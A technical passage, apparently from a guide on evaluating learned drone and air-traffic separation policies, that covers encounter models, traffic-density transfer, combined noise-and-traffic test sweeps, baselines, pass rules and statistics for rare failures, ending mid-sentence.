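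A typical model has two Bayesian networks, which are sets of linked probability tables that record how variables depend on each other. One generates the starting positions and speeds. The other repeatedly generates the next state from the current one to produce a whole trajectory. "Correlated" models generate both aircraft's trajectories together, because air traffic control may have directed them both. "Uncorrelated" models generate two independent trajectories and combine them, which suits aircraft whose pilots fly by sight without such direction. An uncorrelated model could represent a helicopter that passes the warehouse, but not two delivery drones that respond to each other.

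These models describe what happens in an encounter and not how often encounters occur. A separate estimate of traffic density has to supply the missing factor:

NMACs per hour = encounters per hour × probability of an NMAC per encounter

If encounters become twice as common but are otherwise unchanged, the risk ratio stays the same and the number of NMACs per hour doubles.

In *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes*, Underhill and Weinert (2021) tested whether one model can substitute for another. They compared an older model, based on radar tracks of aircraft flying under visual rules, with newer ones based on ADS-B broadcasts from particular types of aircraft. They generated a million three-minute trajectories from each model, divided each variable into bins, and measured how often trajectories from two models fell in the same bins. They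 treated an overlap of at least 85% as strong similarity and 50% or less as poor, choosing both thresholds by judgement.

| Variables | Overlap between radar model and helicopters |
|---|---|
| Altitude and airspace class | 50% |
| Speed and altitude | 50% |
| Turn rate and vertical rate | 93% |

The older model therefore represented how helicopters manoeuvre but put them at the wrong heights and speeds. It represented single-engine aeroplanes much better, with overlaps of 90% for acceleration, 98% for vertical rate and 99% for turn rate over whole trajectories. Underhill and Weinert recommend using several models for low-altitude tests. Without data on traffic density, they found it difficult to justify giving one model more weight than another.

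A high overlap can still hide an important difference. If the aircraft in two airspaces fly straight 90% of the time, their turn rates will overlap by at least 90%, even if one group otherwise makes gentle turns and the other makes sharp ones. Callari and colleagues note that patrol helicopters and hobbyists' powered paragliders turn more often than aircraft cruising at high altitude. A tester should therefore compare the turning aircraft separately and run the policy on both models. If the failure rates differ materially, one model is not a safe substitute for the other, whatever the overlap.

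New types of vehicle have few recorded tracks. For small drones, engineers have used maps of infrastructure to infer where flights might go, and for some new aircraft they have relied on expert judgement. Traffic models built this way depend on assumptions, so the test should vary those assumptions.

### When only the mix changes

The overall failure rate can rise even if the policy handles every type of encounter as well as before. Suppose that crossing encounters fail with a probability of 0.0001 and merging encounters with a probability of 0.004. If 90% of encounters are crossings and 10% are merges, the overall rate is

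0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.00049

If a new depot changes the mix to 60% crossings and 40% merges, the rate is

0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.00166

The rate has more than tripled, although neither probability has changed. Publishing failure rates by encounter type lets an operator with a different mix of encounters do this calculation without rerunning the simulator.

The same idea works for individual encounters. If encounter x has probability p(x) in the tested traffic and q(x) in the new traffic, its weight is

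w = q(x) / p(x)

and the estimated failure rate in the new traffic is

Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if encounter i failed and 0 otherwise. Katz and colleagues' risk ratio similarly weights each encounter, with weights from the encounter model. Deliberately oversampling dangerous encounters, a way of finding rare failures, relies on the same correction.

Reweighting makes the results less precise, because a few encounters now count for a lot. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

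(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Suppose the original test had 9,000 crossings and 1,000 merges. To represent the 60/40 mix, each crossing gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67 and each merge a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to 20,000, which gives an effective sample size of 5,000. This overstates the precision of a failure-rate estimate, because most failures happen in merges, which have the large weights. The expected number of merging failures in the test is only four, and one more or one fewer would change the estimate by about a quarter. The 10,000 encounters therefore estimate this particular rate only about as precisely as 2,600 encounters drawn from the new mix would.

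Reweighting works far less well for whole episodes of continuous traffic. If an episode has ten independent arrivals and each arrival's type shifts from 90/10 to 60/40, the episode's weight is the product of ten likelihood ratios, one per arrival. Each ratio halves the effective sample size, so 10,000 episodes have an effective sample size of about ten. Simulating the new traffic directly is better.

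Reweighting cannot correct for an encounter type that the test never included. If 5% of the new encounters are head-on and the test had none, p(x) is zero for those encounters and their weight is undefined. The formula still produces an estimate because it leaves them out, and the effective sample size does not reveal the omission. If the other 95% fail at a rate of 0.00166, the true overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.0016, if every head-on encounter ends safely, to about 0.052, if every one fails.

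Reweighting also assumes that each type of encounter is as dangerous in the new traffic as in the old. In denser traffic, a third drone may be close to every merge and raise the probability that the merge fails from 0.004 to 0.01. Measuring this increase requires new simulations.

### Training at one density and testing at another

Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024) ran a test of this kind in *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning*. Their simulated drones fly in 16 layers, each 50 feet high, and each layer allows a 45° range of headings. Most drones cruise straight ahead at 10 m/s. About 5% climb or descend through the layers, and only these drones are responsible for avoiding the others. An intrusion occurs when two drones in the same layer come within 50 m of each other.

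The simulator uses Little's law to calculate the arrival rate needed for a given density. Drones flying straight take an average of 471 seconds to cross the circular airspace, which has a radius of 3 km, so keeping 206 of them in the air requires a new one every 2.3 seconds. For each heading, the simulator spaces the possible entry points evenly across the width of the circle, because spacing them evenly around its edge would crowd the outer parts. Few of the drones manoeuvre, so the density hardly depends on the policy.

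The learned policy controls heading, horizontal speed and vertical speed. Its only reward is a penalty of 0.25 per intrusion at every time step. Its input covers at most the three most urgent intruders, so the same network can run at any traffic density. The baseline is a geometric method based on MVP.

In one experiment, Groot and colleagues trained a separate policy at each of six traffic densities and tested it at that same density. The densities ranged from 25 to 300 drones per square nautical mile, or about 7 to 87 per square kilometre, across all the layers.

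| Density (per square nautical mile) | Geometric method: intrusions per 1,000 manoeuvres | Learned policy: intrusions per 1,000 manoeuvres | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.64 | 4.97 | +87.5% |
| 50 | 2.77 | 5.17 | +86.3% |
| 100 | 7.73 | 6.40 | −17.3% |
| 150 | 12.3 | 12.0 | −2.5% |
| 200 | 18.2 | 20.4 | +12.3% |
| 300 | 35.0 | 24.5 | −29.9% |

Groot and colleagues conclude that the learned method copes better as density rises. The results at the lowest and highest densities support this, but those in between show no steady trend. If density alone determined which method was better, the better method would probably change only once as density rose, but it changes three times.

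The learned policy's intrusion rate rises by 70% when traffic increases by a third, from 150 to 200, but by only 20% when traffic increases by half, from 200 to 300. Variation between training runs is a plausible explanation, because each row has a different trained policy and an unlucky run at 200 would produce this pattern. The study reports no repeated training runs, so it cannot separate this variation from the effect of density.

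Chance in the tests may also have contributed. The geometric method involves no training, yet its intrusion rate rises by only 5% when density doubles from 25 to 50 and then by 179% when it doubles again. Too few intrusions at the lowest densities could explain this, but the study does not report the number of test manoeuvres. The learned policy's disadvantage at a density of 25 is 2.3 intrusions per 1,000 manoeuvres, much smaller than its advantage of 10.5 at 300.

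In the other experiment, a train-by-test comparison, Groot and colleagues trained policies at densities of 25, 300 and 2,000, and tested all three at densities from 25 to 300. The policy trained in the lightest traffic transferred poorly to denser traffic, taking longer to climb and descend as density rose. They suggest that it had learned to loiter until a gap appeared, which works only when the layers are fairly empty.

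Transfer in the other direction was much better. The policies trained at 300 and 2,000 had similar intrusion rates up to a test density of 150. Above that, the policy trained at 2,000 did better, even at 300, the density the other policy was trained at. It also beat the specialists from the first experiment at almost every density.

At the lightest traffic densities, 25 and 50, the policy trained at 2,000 no longer had fewer intrusions than the geometric method, and its intrusions were deeper than at higher densities. Testing only with added traffic would not reveal this. Groot and colleagues suggest that such a policy may not work well below a certain density.

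The paper gives two reasons why dense training helps. Intrusions are rare in light traffic, so most of the training data contain no information about avoiding them. Dense traffic also produces more conflicts with several drones at once. It recommends training on traffic much more complex than the policy will face, even if that traffic is unrealistic. This is reasonable to test elsewhere, but the evidence comes from one task in which the cruising drones never react. In a landing queue, where every drone adjusts to the others, very dense training traffic might teach a policy to stop and wait.

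A comparison like this should include a policy trained at each test density. Otherwise, it is easy to mistake harder traffic for poor transfer. Between densities of 25 and 300, intrusions rose 13-fold for the geometric method and about fivefold for the specialists. A useful measure is therefore

transfer loss = failure rate of the transferred policy − failure rate of a policy trained on the test traffic

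with several training runs of each. A negative value means that the transferred policy beats the specialist.

Some methods vary traffic density during training. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) starts with three intruders on one route and ends with 36 on twelve routes. The policy moves up a stage after succeeding in at least 90 of the last 100 episodes. The required separation also grows at each stage, from 4.5 to 10 km, so density alone cannot explain the final policy's performance.

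### New routes

Traffic density may matter less than the shape of the routes. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) trained policies for road vehicles at one density and tested them at lower and higher densities. The success rate did not change, although journeys took longer in heavier traffic. Narrower lanes lowered the success rate more at intersections than at roundabouts and bottlenecks, where they had little effect.

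Aziz and Wei tested air-taxi policies on route structures not used in training. Their policies use a transformer, a type of neural network that can process a varying number of intruders. In training, two routes crossed at a random angle. The new structures were a merge of three routes, a three-route merge followed by a crossing, and a set of random routes with one bend each. Aziz and Wei trained each version of the network three times. The table gives the average time in loss of separation per episode, summed over all pairs of aircraft.

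| Traffic | One-layer network | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Two crossing routes (training) | 1,016 s | 899 s |
| Three-way merge | 30 s | 713 s |
| Merge, then crossing | 97 s | 599 s |
| Random routes | 1,569 s | 1,654 s |

The one-layer network also averaged no more than 0.003 NMACs per episode on each of the new structures. Aziz and Wei conclude that it generalises well, and the comparison with the three-layer network supports that conclusion. The three-layer network spent less time in loss of separation on the training routes but far more at the merges, so performance on the training traffic did not predict which network would do better elsewhere.

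However, the merging routes seem to have been easier than the training routes. With the one-layer network, aircraft spent about 34 times as long in loss of separation in training as at the three-way merge. Every aircraft in both merging tests had a desired speed of 110 knots, compared with anything from 60 to 120 knots in training, so there was less overtaking. The training routes could also meet almost head-on, and a policy that controls only speed cannot resolve such conflicts.

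The random routes had at most ten aircraft per episode instead of twenty, which lowered their average and made them look easier than they were. With 7 or more aircraft present at once, the one-layer network averaged 3,626 seconds in loss of separation on the random routes, compared with 1,120 seconds on the training routes with 6 to 10 present.

Part of this time may come from the arrival schedule. At 110 knots, two aircraft that enter the same route 60 seconds apart are 1.8 nautical miles apart, well inside the 5-nautical-mile protected zone. No policy can prevent a loss of separation that already exists when an aircraft appears. Running the schedule with no avoidance would help show how many losses begin this way.

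### New schedules from the same generator

In *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM*, Murthy, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested policies on new schedules while keeping the routes unchanged. They simulated air taxis over South Austin, Texas, with a policy that moves each aircraft between five altitudes. They generated 20 schedules by randomly varying the departure times and the number of aircraft on each route (with a standard deviation of 25%). Aircraft from the same site left 120 to 150 seconds apart. They trained policies on some schedules and tested them on the rest.

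| Training schedules | Losses of separation on training schedules | Losses on unseen schedules | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.681 | 0.938 | +0.257 |
| 5 | 1.340 | 1.787 | +0.447 |
| 10 | 1.146 | 1.021 | −0.125 |
| 15 | 1.365 | 1.021 | −0.344 |

They conclude that the generalisation gap becomes negligible with 10 or 15 training schedules. But the policy trained on a single schedule had the fewest losses on unseen schedules. The gap closed mainly because losses on the training schedules were higher. An operator cares about losses on new traffic, not the gap. Some gaps were negative, probably by chance or because the test schedules were easier, since there is no obvious reason for a policy to do better on traffic it has not seen. The policies were also tested on different numbers of new schedules, up to 19 for the policy trained on one schedule and only five for the policy trained on 15.

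All 20 schedules came from the same generator, with the same routes and the same range of departure gaps. The test therefore shows how the policies handle new samples of familiar traffic, but not what happens if departures are 60 seconds apart or a new route opens. Testing a real change in traffic requires schedules from outside the generator's range.

A learned policy that generalises well may still be less safe than a simple rule. Murthy and colleagues also tested a rule under which incoming routes take turns at each intersection while aircraft on the other routes wait. It had no losses of separation, while a learned policy trained for both separation and low noise averaged 4.3 per schedule. However, the rule increased the average journey time from 585 to 635 seconds.

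### Vehicles that behave differently

Changing the behaviour of the other vehicles is harder than changing their number, because behaviour has no single scale. The study of heterogeneous drone fleets put two fleets with separately trained policies in the same airspace over a suburb of Dallas. The fleets learned to keep apart, and a learned policy was safer alongside a rule-based fleet than alongside another learned one. The learned policies adapted to the other fleet during training, so the result does not show how a finished policy would perform alongside an operator's fleet that was absent from its training.

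Human pilots are less predictable than either fleet. *Reinforcement Learning for UAV Adaptive Conflict Detection and Resolution with VFR-dominated Aircraft* (2026) trained a drone policy to avoid crewed aircraft flying under visual flight rules, and randomly varied how those aircraft flew. The trained policy responded to sudden intrusions and produced collision-free trajectories. Random variation in training is sensible, but if the pilots in the test come from the same model as those in training, the test has the same limitation as Murthy and colleagues' test on unseen schedules.

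Callari and colleagues used methods that require no training for a similar problem. Their drone predicts that the intruder will keep its present course and speed, which approximates the behavior of a pilot who has not seen the drone. They compared steering away from the intruder's predicted position at the CPA with steering away from the plane that contains both aircraft's directions of travel. Steering away from the plane had a substantially lower risk ratio in simulated encounters. This method suits cameras because they measure an intruder's direction well but its distance poorly, which puts most of the error in the predicted position close to that plane. A learned policy for mixed traffic should be compared with a method like this as well as with MVP.

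At the warehouse roof, a tester could keep the arrival schedule fixed and replace 0%, 10%, 30% and 50% of the drones with visitors. Separate tests would use visitors that hold their course, brake, turn the opposite way from the trained drones, or switch to a different manoeuvre partway through. At least one of these behaviours should be absent from training. These tests would not establish whether real visitors react like simulated ones, but a policy that fails when a visitor holds its course is not ready for mixed traffic.

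## Laying out a sweep over noise and traffic together

A policy can do well in a noise sweep with light traffic and in a traffic sweep with exact positions, but still fail when noise and heavy traffic occur together. This invented example for the warehouse roof gives losses of separation per 100 flight hours; the limit in the safety claim is 10.

| Invented figures | Exact positions | 30 m errors |
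|---|---|---|
| One arrival a minute | 2 | 3 |
| Three arrivals a minute | 4 | 19 |

Noise alone adds 1 loss and heavier traffic alone adds 2. If the two effects simply added up, the last cell would be 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The interaction is the amount by which the effect of noise in heavy traffic differs from its effect in light traffic:

interaction = (19 − 4) − (3 − 2) = 14

One possible reason noise does more harm in heavy traffic is that drones have less spare room when they pass each other. Suppose that drones usually pass 120 m apart in light traffic and 65 m apart in heavy traffic, and that each has a 50 m protected zone. A position error that brings a pair 30 m closer than the policy intended would leave them a safe 90 m apart in light traffic, but only 35 m apart in heavy traffic, which is a loss of separation. Noise can also make the traffic heavier, because needless braking keeps drones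 in the air for longer.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale. In the example, noise multiplies the rate by 1.5 in light traffic, and heavier traffic multiplies it by 2 when positions are exact. If the two factors simply multiplied, the last cell would be 6, so 19 is about 3.2 times the expected figure. A result of exactly 6 would have been an interaction of 1 by subtraction and no interaction by ratio. Subtraction suits a claim with an absolute limit. Ratios suit a statistical model such as

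log(rate) = a + bN + cT + dNT

where N is the noise level and T the arrival rate. If d is zero, noise multiplies the rate by the same factor in all traffic. An interaction can also be negative, for instance if heavy traffic already makes every drone fly slowly and a false alarm has little left to change.

### Factors and levels

A factor is a condition that the tester varies, and its levels are the values it takes. The factors should include at least every condition that the safety claim mentions. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 82,620 experiments on cooperating learned policies, in which robustness to one kind of disturbance did not carry over to others. A sweep over random position errors is therefore weak evidence of how a policy will handle lost messages.

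Each factor should be set independently. If every run with position errors also has strong wind, nobody can tell which one caused the extra losses. The levels should include zero and have physical units with a stated meaning, because two sweeps with a level called "30 m" may have very different noise. In their comparison of geometric methods, Rahman and colleagues model an accuracy of 30 m as a standard deviation of 6.1 m per axis. If 30 m were instead a 95% radius, the standard deviation would be 12 m, twice as large.

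For the roof, the tester might choose 95% radii of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 m and four traffic mixes: one, three and five arrivals a minute from the usual directions, and three a minute with 40% coming from a new depot. If training covered errors up to 30 m and one to three arrivals a minute from the usual directions, six of the twenty combinations lie inside both the training range and the safety claim. The other fourteen show how far beyond those conditions the policy keeps working and how abruptly it fails.

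A sweep needs several levels on both sides of the edge of the training range, because safe performance can end on either side of it. The robust policy of Zongo and colleagues began to fail well inside the range of corruption rates it had trained on, while their ordinary policy tolerated some corruption without having trained on any.

### Grids, samples and boundaries

A full grid runs every combination of levels. It's easy to read, and it lets you calculate each interaction directly. It is usually the best choice for two factors, but six factors at five levels each would need 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations.

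A space-filling sample spreads fewer points over the same ranges. The Latin hypercube, a common version, divides the range of each factor into as many slices as there are points, say 100. It then shuffles each factor's slices separately and combines them into points, so every slice is used exactly once. The 100 runs try 100 different noise sizes and 100 different arrival rates, and a fitted model such as the one above estimates the results between them.

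Such a sample contains few points where several factors are extreme at once. On average, 4 of the 100 points fall in the top fifth of both noise and density. The expected number in the top fifth of all six factors is 0.0064, so the tester has to add the harshest combinations by hand. The method also works poorly for factors without a natural order, such as route layout, and a practical compromise is to run a separate sample for each layout.

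Whichever design the tester starts with, the next runs should go near the boundary where the policy crosses the safety limit. If three arrivals a minute are safe with 15 m errors and unsafe with 30 m errors, a run at 22 m roughly halves the uncertain interval. One of these results can fall on the wrong side of the limit by chance, so the points next to the boundary need more episodes than the rest. The boundary is a line across the grid, and an operator can use its slope to work out how much to reduce arrivals when GPS accuracy gets worse.

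### Controllers to compare

The sweep can use three baselines. Flying with no avoidance measures the danger in the traffic itself. Comparing the robustly trained policy with a geometric method such as MVP shows whether learning was worth the effort. Comparing it with the same learned policy without robust training isolates the benefit of that training. The 2025 drone study by Vlaskin and colleagues included the last two baselines.

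The choice of geometric method matters too. Rahman and colleagues found that MVP's advantage over the velocity obstacle method was largest when the drones' relative speed was low, as is common when drones merge into a queue. They also note that a designer can tune the look-ahead time and protected zone to reach a target level of safety. A tester who tunes the learned policy but leaves MVP at its default settings gives the learned policy an unfair advantage.

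All the controllers should receive the same reports with the same errors, at the same update interval. Unequal intervals made the landing-flow comparison hard to interpret. The controllers should also have the same manoeuvres available. If the policy can only change speed, the tester could run MVP twice, once limited to speed changes and once free to turn. Comparing the policy with the first run tests the decision rules, and comparing the two MVP runs shows how much performance MVP loses without turns.

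Learned policies also need comparable amounts of training. *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden, 2023) compares a new learning method trained on 2.36 billion steps of experience with an older one trained on 256 million. Both went through 10,000 training iterations, so the comparison is fair in that sense, but it cannot separate the quality of the new method from the effect of nine times as much experience.

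### Conditions to keep back

The tester should hold back some conditions until the policy and all its settings are final. Aziz and Wei warn that learned separation policies often overfit to particular airspace structures, so these conditions should include at least one route layout. The tester might also hold back one kind of sensor error and one kind of visitor behaviour. New random seeds alone are too weak a test because they only produce more of the same kind of traffic.

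Designers can overfit to test conditions by using them to choose a setting, even if the policy never trains on them. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, the best assumed error bound depended on the real error. A low bound left many near mid-air collisions (NMACs) once errors grew, while the highest bound caused extra NMACs when positions were exact. A bound of 0.7 gave the best balance, but the main results for that setting come from the same sweep used to choose it. It would have been better to choose the bound on half of the noise levels and report results on the other half, and better still to test it on new traffic.

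Held-out conditions work only once. If the policy fails under them and the designers retrain it in response, those conditions have become part of development, and the next version must be tested under new ones.

### What the full layout costs

Five noise levels and four traffic mixes make 20 combinations. Training two recipes five times each, one with robust training and one without, gives ten policies. Testing each policy on every combination makes 200 cells. At 2,000 episodes per cell, the sweep takes 400,000 episodes.

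MVP adds 20 cells, or 40,000 episodes. Flying without avoidance adds only four cells, because drones that ignore position reports fly the same way at every noise level. The total is 448,000 episodes. If each episode takes 20 seconds on one processor core, the sweep takes about 104 days on one core, or 39 hours on 64 cores.

These invented results for the robust recipe are averages over its five training runs, in losses per 100 flight hours.

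| Traffic | 0 m | 15 m | 30 m | 45 m | 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a minute | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 a minute | 4 | 7 | 19 | 34 | 60 |
| 5 a minute | 9 | 21 | 48 | 80 | 120 |
| 3 a minute, new depot | 6 | 12 | 27 | 45 | 71 |

A tester who varied one condition at a time would run only the tests in the top row and left column. All eight results there are below the limit of 10, but eleven of the other twelve are above it.

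Most of the 400,000 episodes for the learned policies go to cells whose result is obvious early on. If an episode covers about one flight hour, 200 episodes in the worst cell would produce some 240 losses, when a policy exactly at the limit would produce about 20. The tester could therefore run the sweep in stages:

| Stage | Episodes |
|---|---|
| 200 episodes in each of the 200 cells | 40,000 |
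| 1,800 more in the six combinations covered by the claim, for all ten policies | 108,000 |
| 1,000 in each of four new combinations near the boundary, for all ten policies | 40,000 |
| Total | 188,000 |

This takes less than half the computing and locates the boundary more precisely than the full grid. The combinations in the claim keep their 2,000 episodes even if the early results show no losses, because 200 such episodes are weak evidence of a low loss rate. Dropping four of the five training runs would save more computing, but the result would apply only to a single network, not to the training procedure.

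### The pass rule

The tester should write down the rule for passing before the first run. Otherwise it is tempting to find reasons afterwards why the 19 in the table does not count. For the roof, the rule might be:

*In each of the six combinations, each of the five robust policies must have an upper 95% confidence limit below 10 losses of separation per 100 flight hours, must have no more losses than MVP on the same schedules, and must add no more than one minute to MVP's average flight time. An episode that crashes or runs out of time counts as a failure.*

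The clause about simulation crashes prevents the common distortion of leaving out episodes that stall. Stalls may be more likely in crowded, tangled traffic, so omitting those episodes would remove some of the most dangerous ones. The clause about flight time stops a policy from passing by keeping every aircraft in a holding pattern.

The invented policy fails this rule, although its average over the six combinations is only 6.2. Any summary should therefore report the worst cell beside the average. In the runtime filtering study, the observation filter's worst reported NMAC rate was four times its average, and that worst rate occurred both at the largest error and with no error. The result with exact positions may matter most to an operator whose GPS is usually good.

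The worst cell also tends to look worse than it is. If twenty cells all had a true average of 10 losses, the highest count among them would typically be about 16. Rerunning the worst cell with new seeds gives a fairer figure, as long as the report includes both results.

### What earlier studies combined

Published sweeps have usually varied several conditions but combined few of them. *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning* (Badea, Groot and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy to steer ten airliners through a randomly shaped sector with 5-nautical-mile separation. Some runs combined errors of up to 500 m in the reported position of each surrounding aircraft with wind of up to 30 m/s. In separate runs, aircraft waited up to 3 seconds before carrying out a command.

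| Conditions | Intrusions per episode |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 0.52 |
| Position errors in half of the steps, with wind | 0.48 |
| Position errors in every step, with wind | 0.79 |
| Delay in half of the steps | 0.78 |
| Delay in every step | 0.83 |

Each row is a separately trained policy, so the table shows how well the training method works when training includes the disturbance, not how one policy degrades. The small improvement in the second row is well within chance, since it comes from averages over 100 episodes, or roughly 48 intrusions against 52. Badea and colleagues suggest that errors may make the policy react earlier or break the symmetry of head-on encounters, which is plausible, but a difference this small doesn't need an explanation yet.

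The position errors were also small, at most about 5% of the required separation. The delays amounted to larger position errors, since an aircraft flying at 500 knots covers about 770 m in 3 seconds.

Traffic had a much bigger effect than noise. When Badea and colleagues tested the policy trained with ten aircraft on twenty, intrusions rose from 0.52 to 7.22 per episode. The number of aircraft pairs about quadruples, so intrusions per pair more than tripled. They ran this test only without uncertainty, so we can't tell from these results whether a 500 m error that barely matters among ten aircraft would matter among twenty. An interaction between noise and traffic would appear in that untested combination.

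In their 2023 study of air taxis over New York, Brittain and colleagues varied fleet size and tested each size with both exact and noisy sensing. The aircraft flew between 29 landing sites along existing helicopter routes, in five lanes stacked 300 feet apart. The study evaluated two learned policies, one new and one older, on 100 three-hour periods of traffic. The policies controlled speed and altitude, and both had fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than aircraft with no avoidance. The new policy had a lower risk ratio with noise than the older one had with exact positions.

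The horizontal noise had a standard deviation of 0.0001 degrees, about 11 m north to south and 8 m east to west, which is small compared with the horizontal NMAC distance of 500 feet (152 m). The vertical noise had a standard deviation of 100 feet, equal to the vertical NMAC distance. The result is therefore better evidence about altitude errors than about horizontal errors. Fleet size is a loose measure of density because parking space limited the traffic to about 200 aircraft in the air at once.

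At a fleet size of 100, the study varied two more conditions and reported them separately. The first was the probability that an aircraft could receive any information about the others, decided once for its whole flight. The new policy kept its lead, which grew as communication got worse. The second was the share of aircraft that had an avoidance policy. The new policy was much safer when more than 75% of aircraft were equipped, with a risk ratio of 0.05 at 95% or more. At 75% or less, the older policy was safer, so a tester who ran only fully equipped traffic would have picked the wrong policy for that airspace.

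The missing combination could matter. Suppose 85% of aircraft are equipped and 85% can receive messages. Both figures are above 75%, but if they are independent, only 72% of aircraft have both. The ranking might then reverse if an aircraft that receives nothing behaves much like an unequipped one. The study also has no geometric baseline, so it doesn't show whether MVP would have beaten both policies in mixed traffic.

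*Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution under uncertain perturbations* (Fremond, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a ground-based service for drones and air taxis under position noise, communication loss and sensor faults. Some of the traffic was non-cooperative, meaning it did not follow the service's instructions. The most resilient version, trained on several disturbances together and evaluated in non-cooperative traffic, had a third as many critical safety violations as a version trained in ideal conditions. It stayed robust in mixed traffic when the non-cooperative aircraft kept to a fixed intention, but was somewhat weaker when all the traffic was non-cooperative and could change its intentions.

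This is good evidence that training on mixed disturbances helps, but the threefold reduction doesn't show whether noise and traffic interact. Testing for an interaction requires separate counts for noise with cooperative traffic, noise with non-cooperative traffic, exact positions with cooperative traffic, and exact positions with non-cooperative traffic. Fremond and colleagues also found that drones sharing airspace with crewed aircraft remained hazardous because the service's short look-ahead time left it too little time to react. More training on noisy data is unlikely to solve that problem.

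### NASA's simulation framework

The sweep is much easier if the tester can change the controller without rebuilding the simulator. *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues, 2025) describes a NASA system built this way. A simulator called Fe3 models wind and the drones' flight and energy use, and detects conflicts. A separate Python program contains the policy. At each step, Fe3 writes the state of the traffic to memory on the graphics processor, the Python program reads it and returns a heading change, and Fe3 moves the drones forward. The programs signal each other to take turns, and the data stay on the graphics processor, which keeps large batches of simulations fast.

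The demonstration was modest, with two drones at the same altitude starting 4,000 m from the point where their paths crossed, 200 seconds before a collision. The policy could turn the ownship by up to 45° either way and had to resolve the conflict at least a minute before impact. It trained on 150 scenarios for 50 rounds, with a check on the same 100 validation scenarios after each round. The share of resolved conflicts rose, but the policy had not converged by the end. The demonstration included neither sensor noise nor dense traffic. Designers can use the validation scenarios to follow progress, but if they also use them to decide when to stop training, they will need another set for the final test.

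A tester could turn the framework into a test bench for the warehouse roof by replacing the Python policy with MVP or another controller and adding the sensor errors between Fe3's output and the controller's input. The true positions would still be available in Fe3 for scoring. The policy's ten inputs describe only one intruder, so testing in busy traffic would require more inputs and a way to generate arrivals.

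The conflict detector has to receive the noisy positions as well as the policy, because Fe3 calls the policy only after detecting a conflict. If the errors affect only the policy's inputs, the detector still works from exact positions and never misses an intruder, so the test leaves out one of the main ways noise causes collisions.

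## Deciding how many runs and training runs are enough

The sweep for the warehouse roof used 2,000 episodes per cell and five training runs per recipe. Those numbers are more than enough for some claims and far too small for others, depending mainly on how rare the failures are and whether the claim is about one trained policy or the recipe that produced it.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose that a policy fails in a proportion p of episodes. The chance that n independent episodes all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

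upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 episodes this is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three.

| Episodes, all without failure | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.03% |

Zongo and colleagues report "near-zero" NMAC counts from 100 episodes at each corruption rate. Even if none of those episodes had contained an NMAC, the true rate could be as high as 3% of episodes. At that rate, an operator with ten such periods of traffic a day would have an NMAC about every three days.

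Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, is the classic statement of the problem. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same calculation for the air-taxi target of 0.94 collisions per 100,000 flight hours gives about 319,000 flight hours without a collision.

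*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later reply on a system-safety mailing list, objects that this reasoning ignores everything about a car except its mileage. It considers instead how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already had from the many precautions they took before the car reached the road. It concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on that initial confidence. A newly trained policy has little such prior evidence.

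### Small counts

If a test does find failures, the upper limit rises. This table assumes that failures are rare and independent.

| Failures counted | 95% upper limit on the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 17.0 |

Dividing the limit by the number of episodes turns it into a rate. Callari and colleagues used the same method for risk ratios. In simulated encounters with ultralight aircraft, the better of their two avoidance methods had 5 collisions, against 62 when the drone did not manoeuvre. The risk ratio is 5/62, or 8%, but its upper limit is 10.5/62, or 17%.

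For an interval with both a lower and an upper end, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed failure rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The more familiar p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) gives an interval of zero width when there are no failures, so ten episodes without a failure would appear to prove a policy perfect. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a study of automated robot training, reports a Wilson interval of 0 to 28% for 0 out of 10. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends either Wilson intervals or exact Clopper–Pearson intervals for rates near 0 or 1.

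The landing-flow study ranked MVP above a learned policy on a difference that may have been one or two episodes in 10,000. The Wilson interval is 0.005% to 0.073% for two failures and 0 to 0.038% for none, so they overlap heavily. It is more direct to treat each failure as a coin toss. If two controllers are equally safe, each failure is equally likely to occur under either. Two failures would then both occur under the same controller half the time, and five would do so one time in 16. The probability first drops below 5% at six failures.

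With correct positions, the observation filter raised NMACs from 2 to 8. By the same calculation, if those NMACs were independent, two equally safe controllers would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

### Comparing failure rates and measuring rare ones

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, each controller needs about

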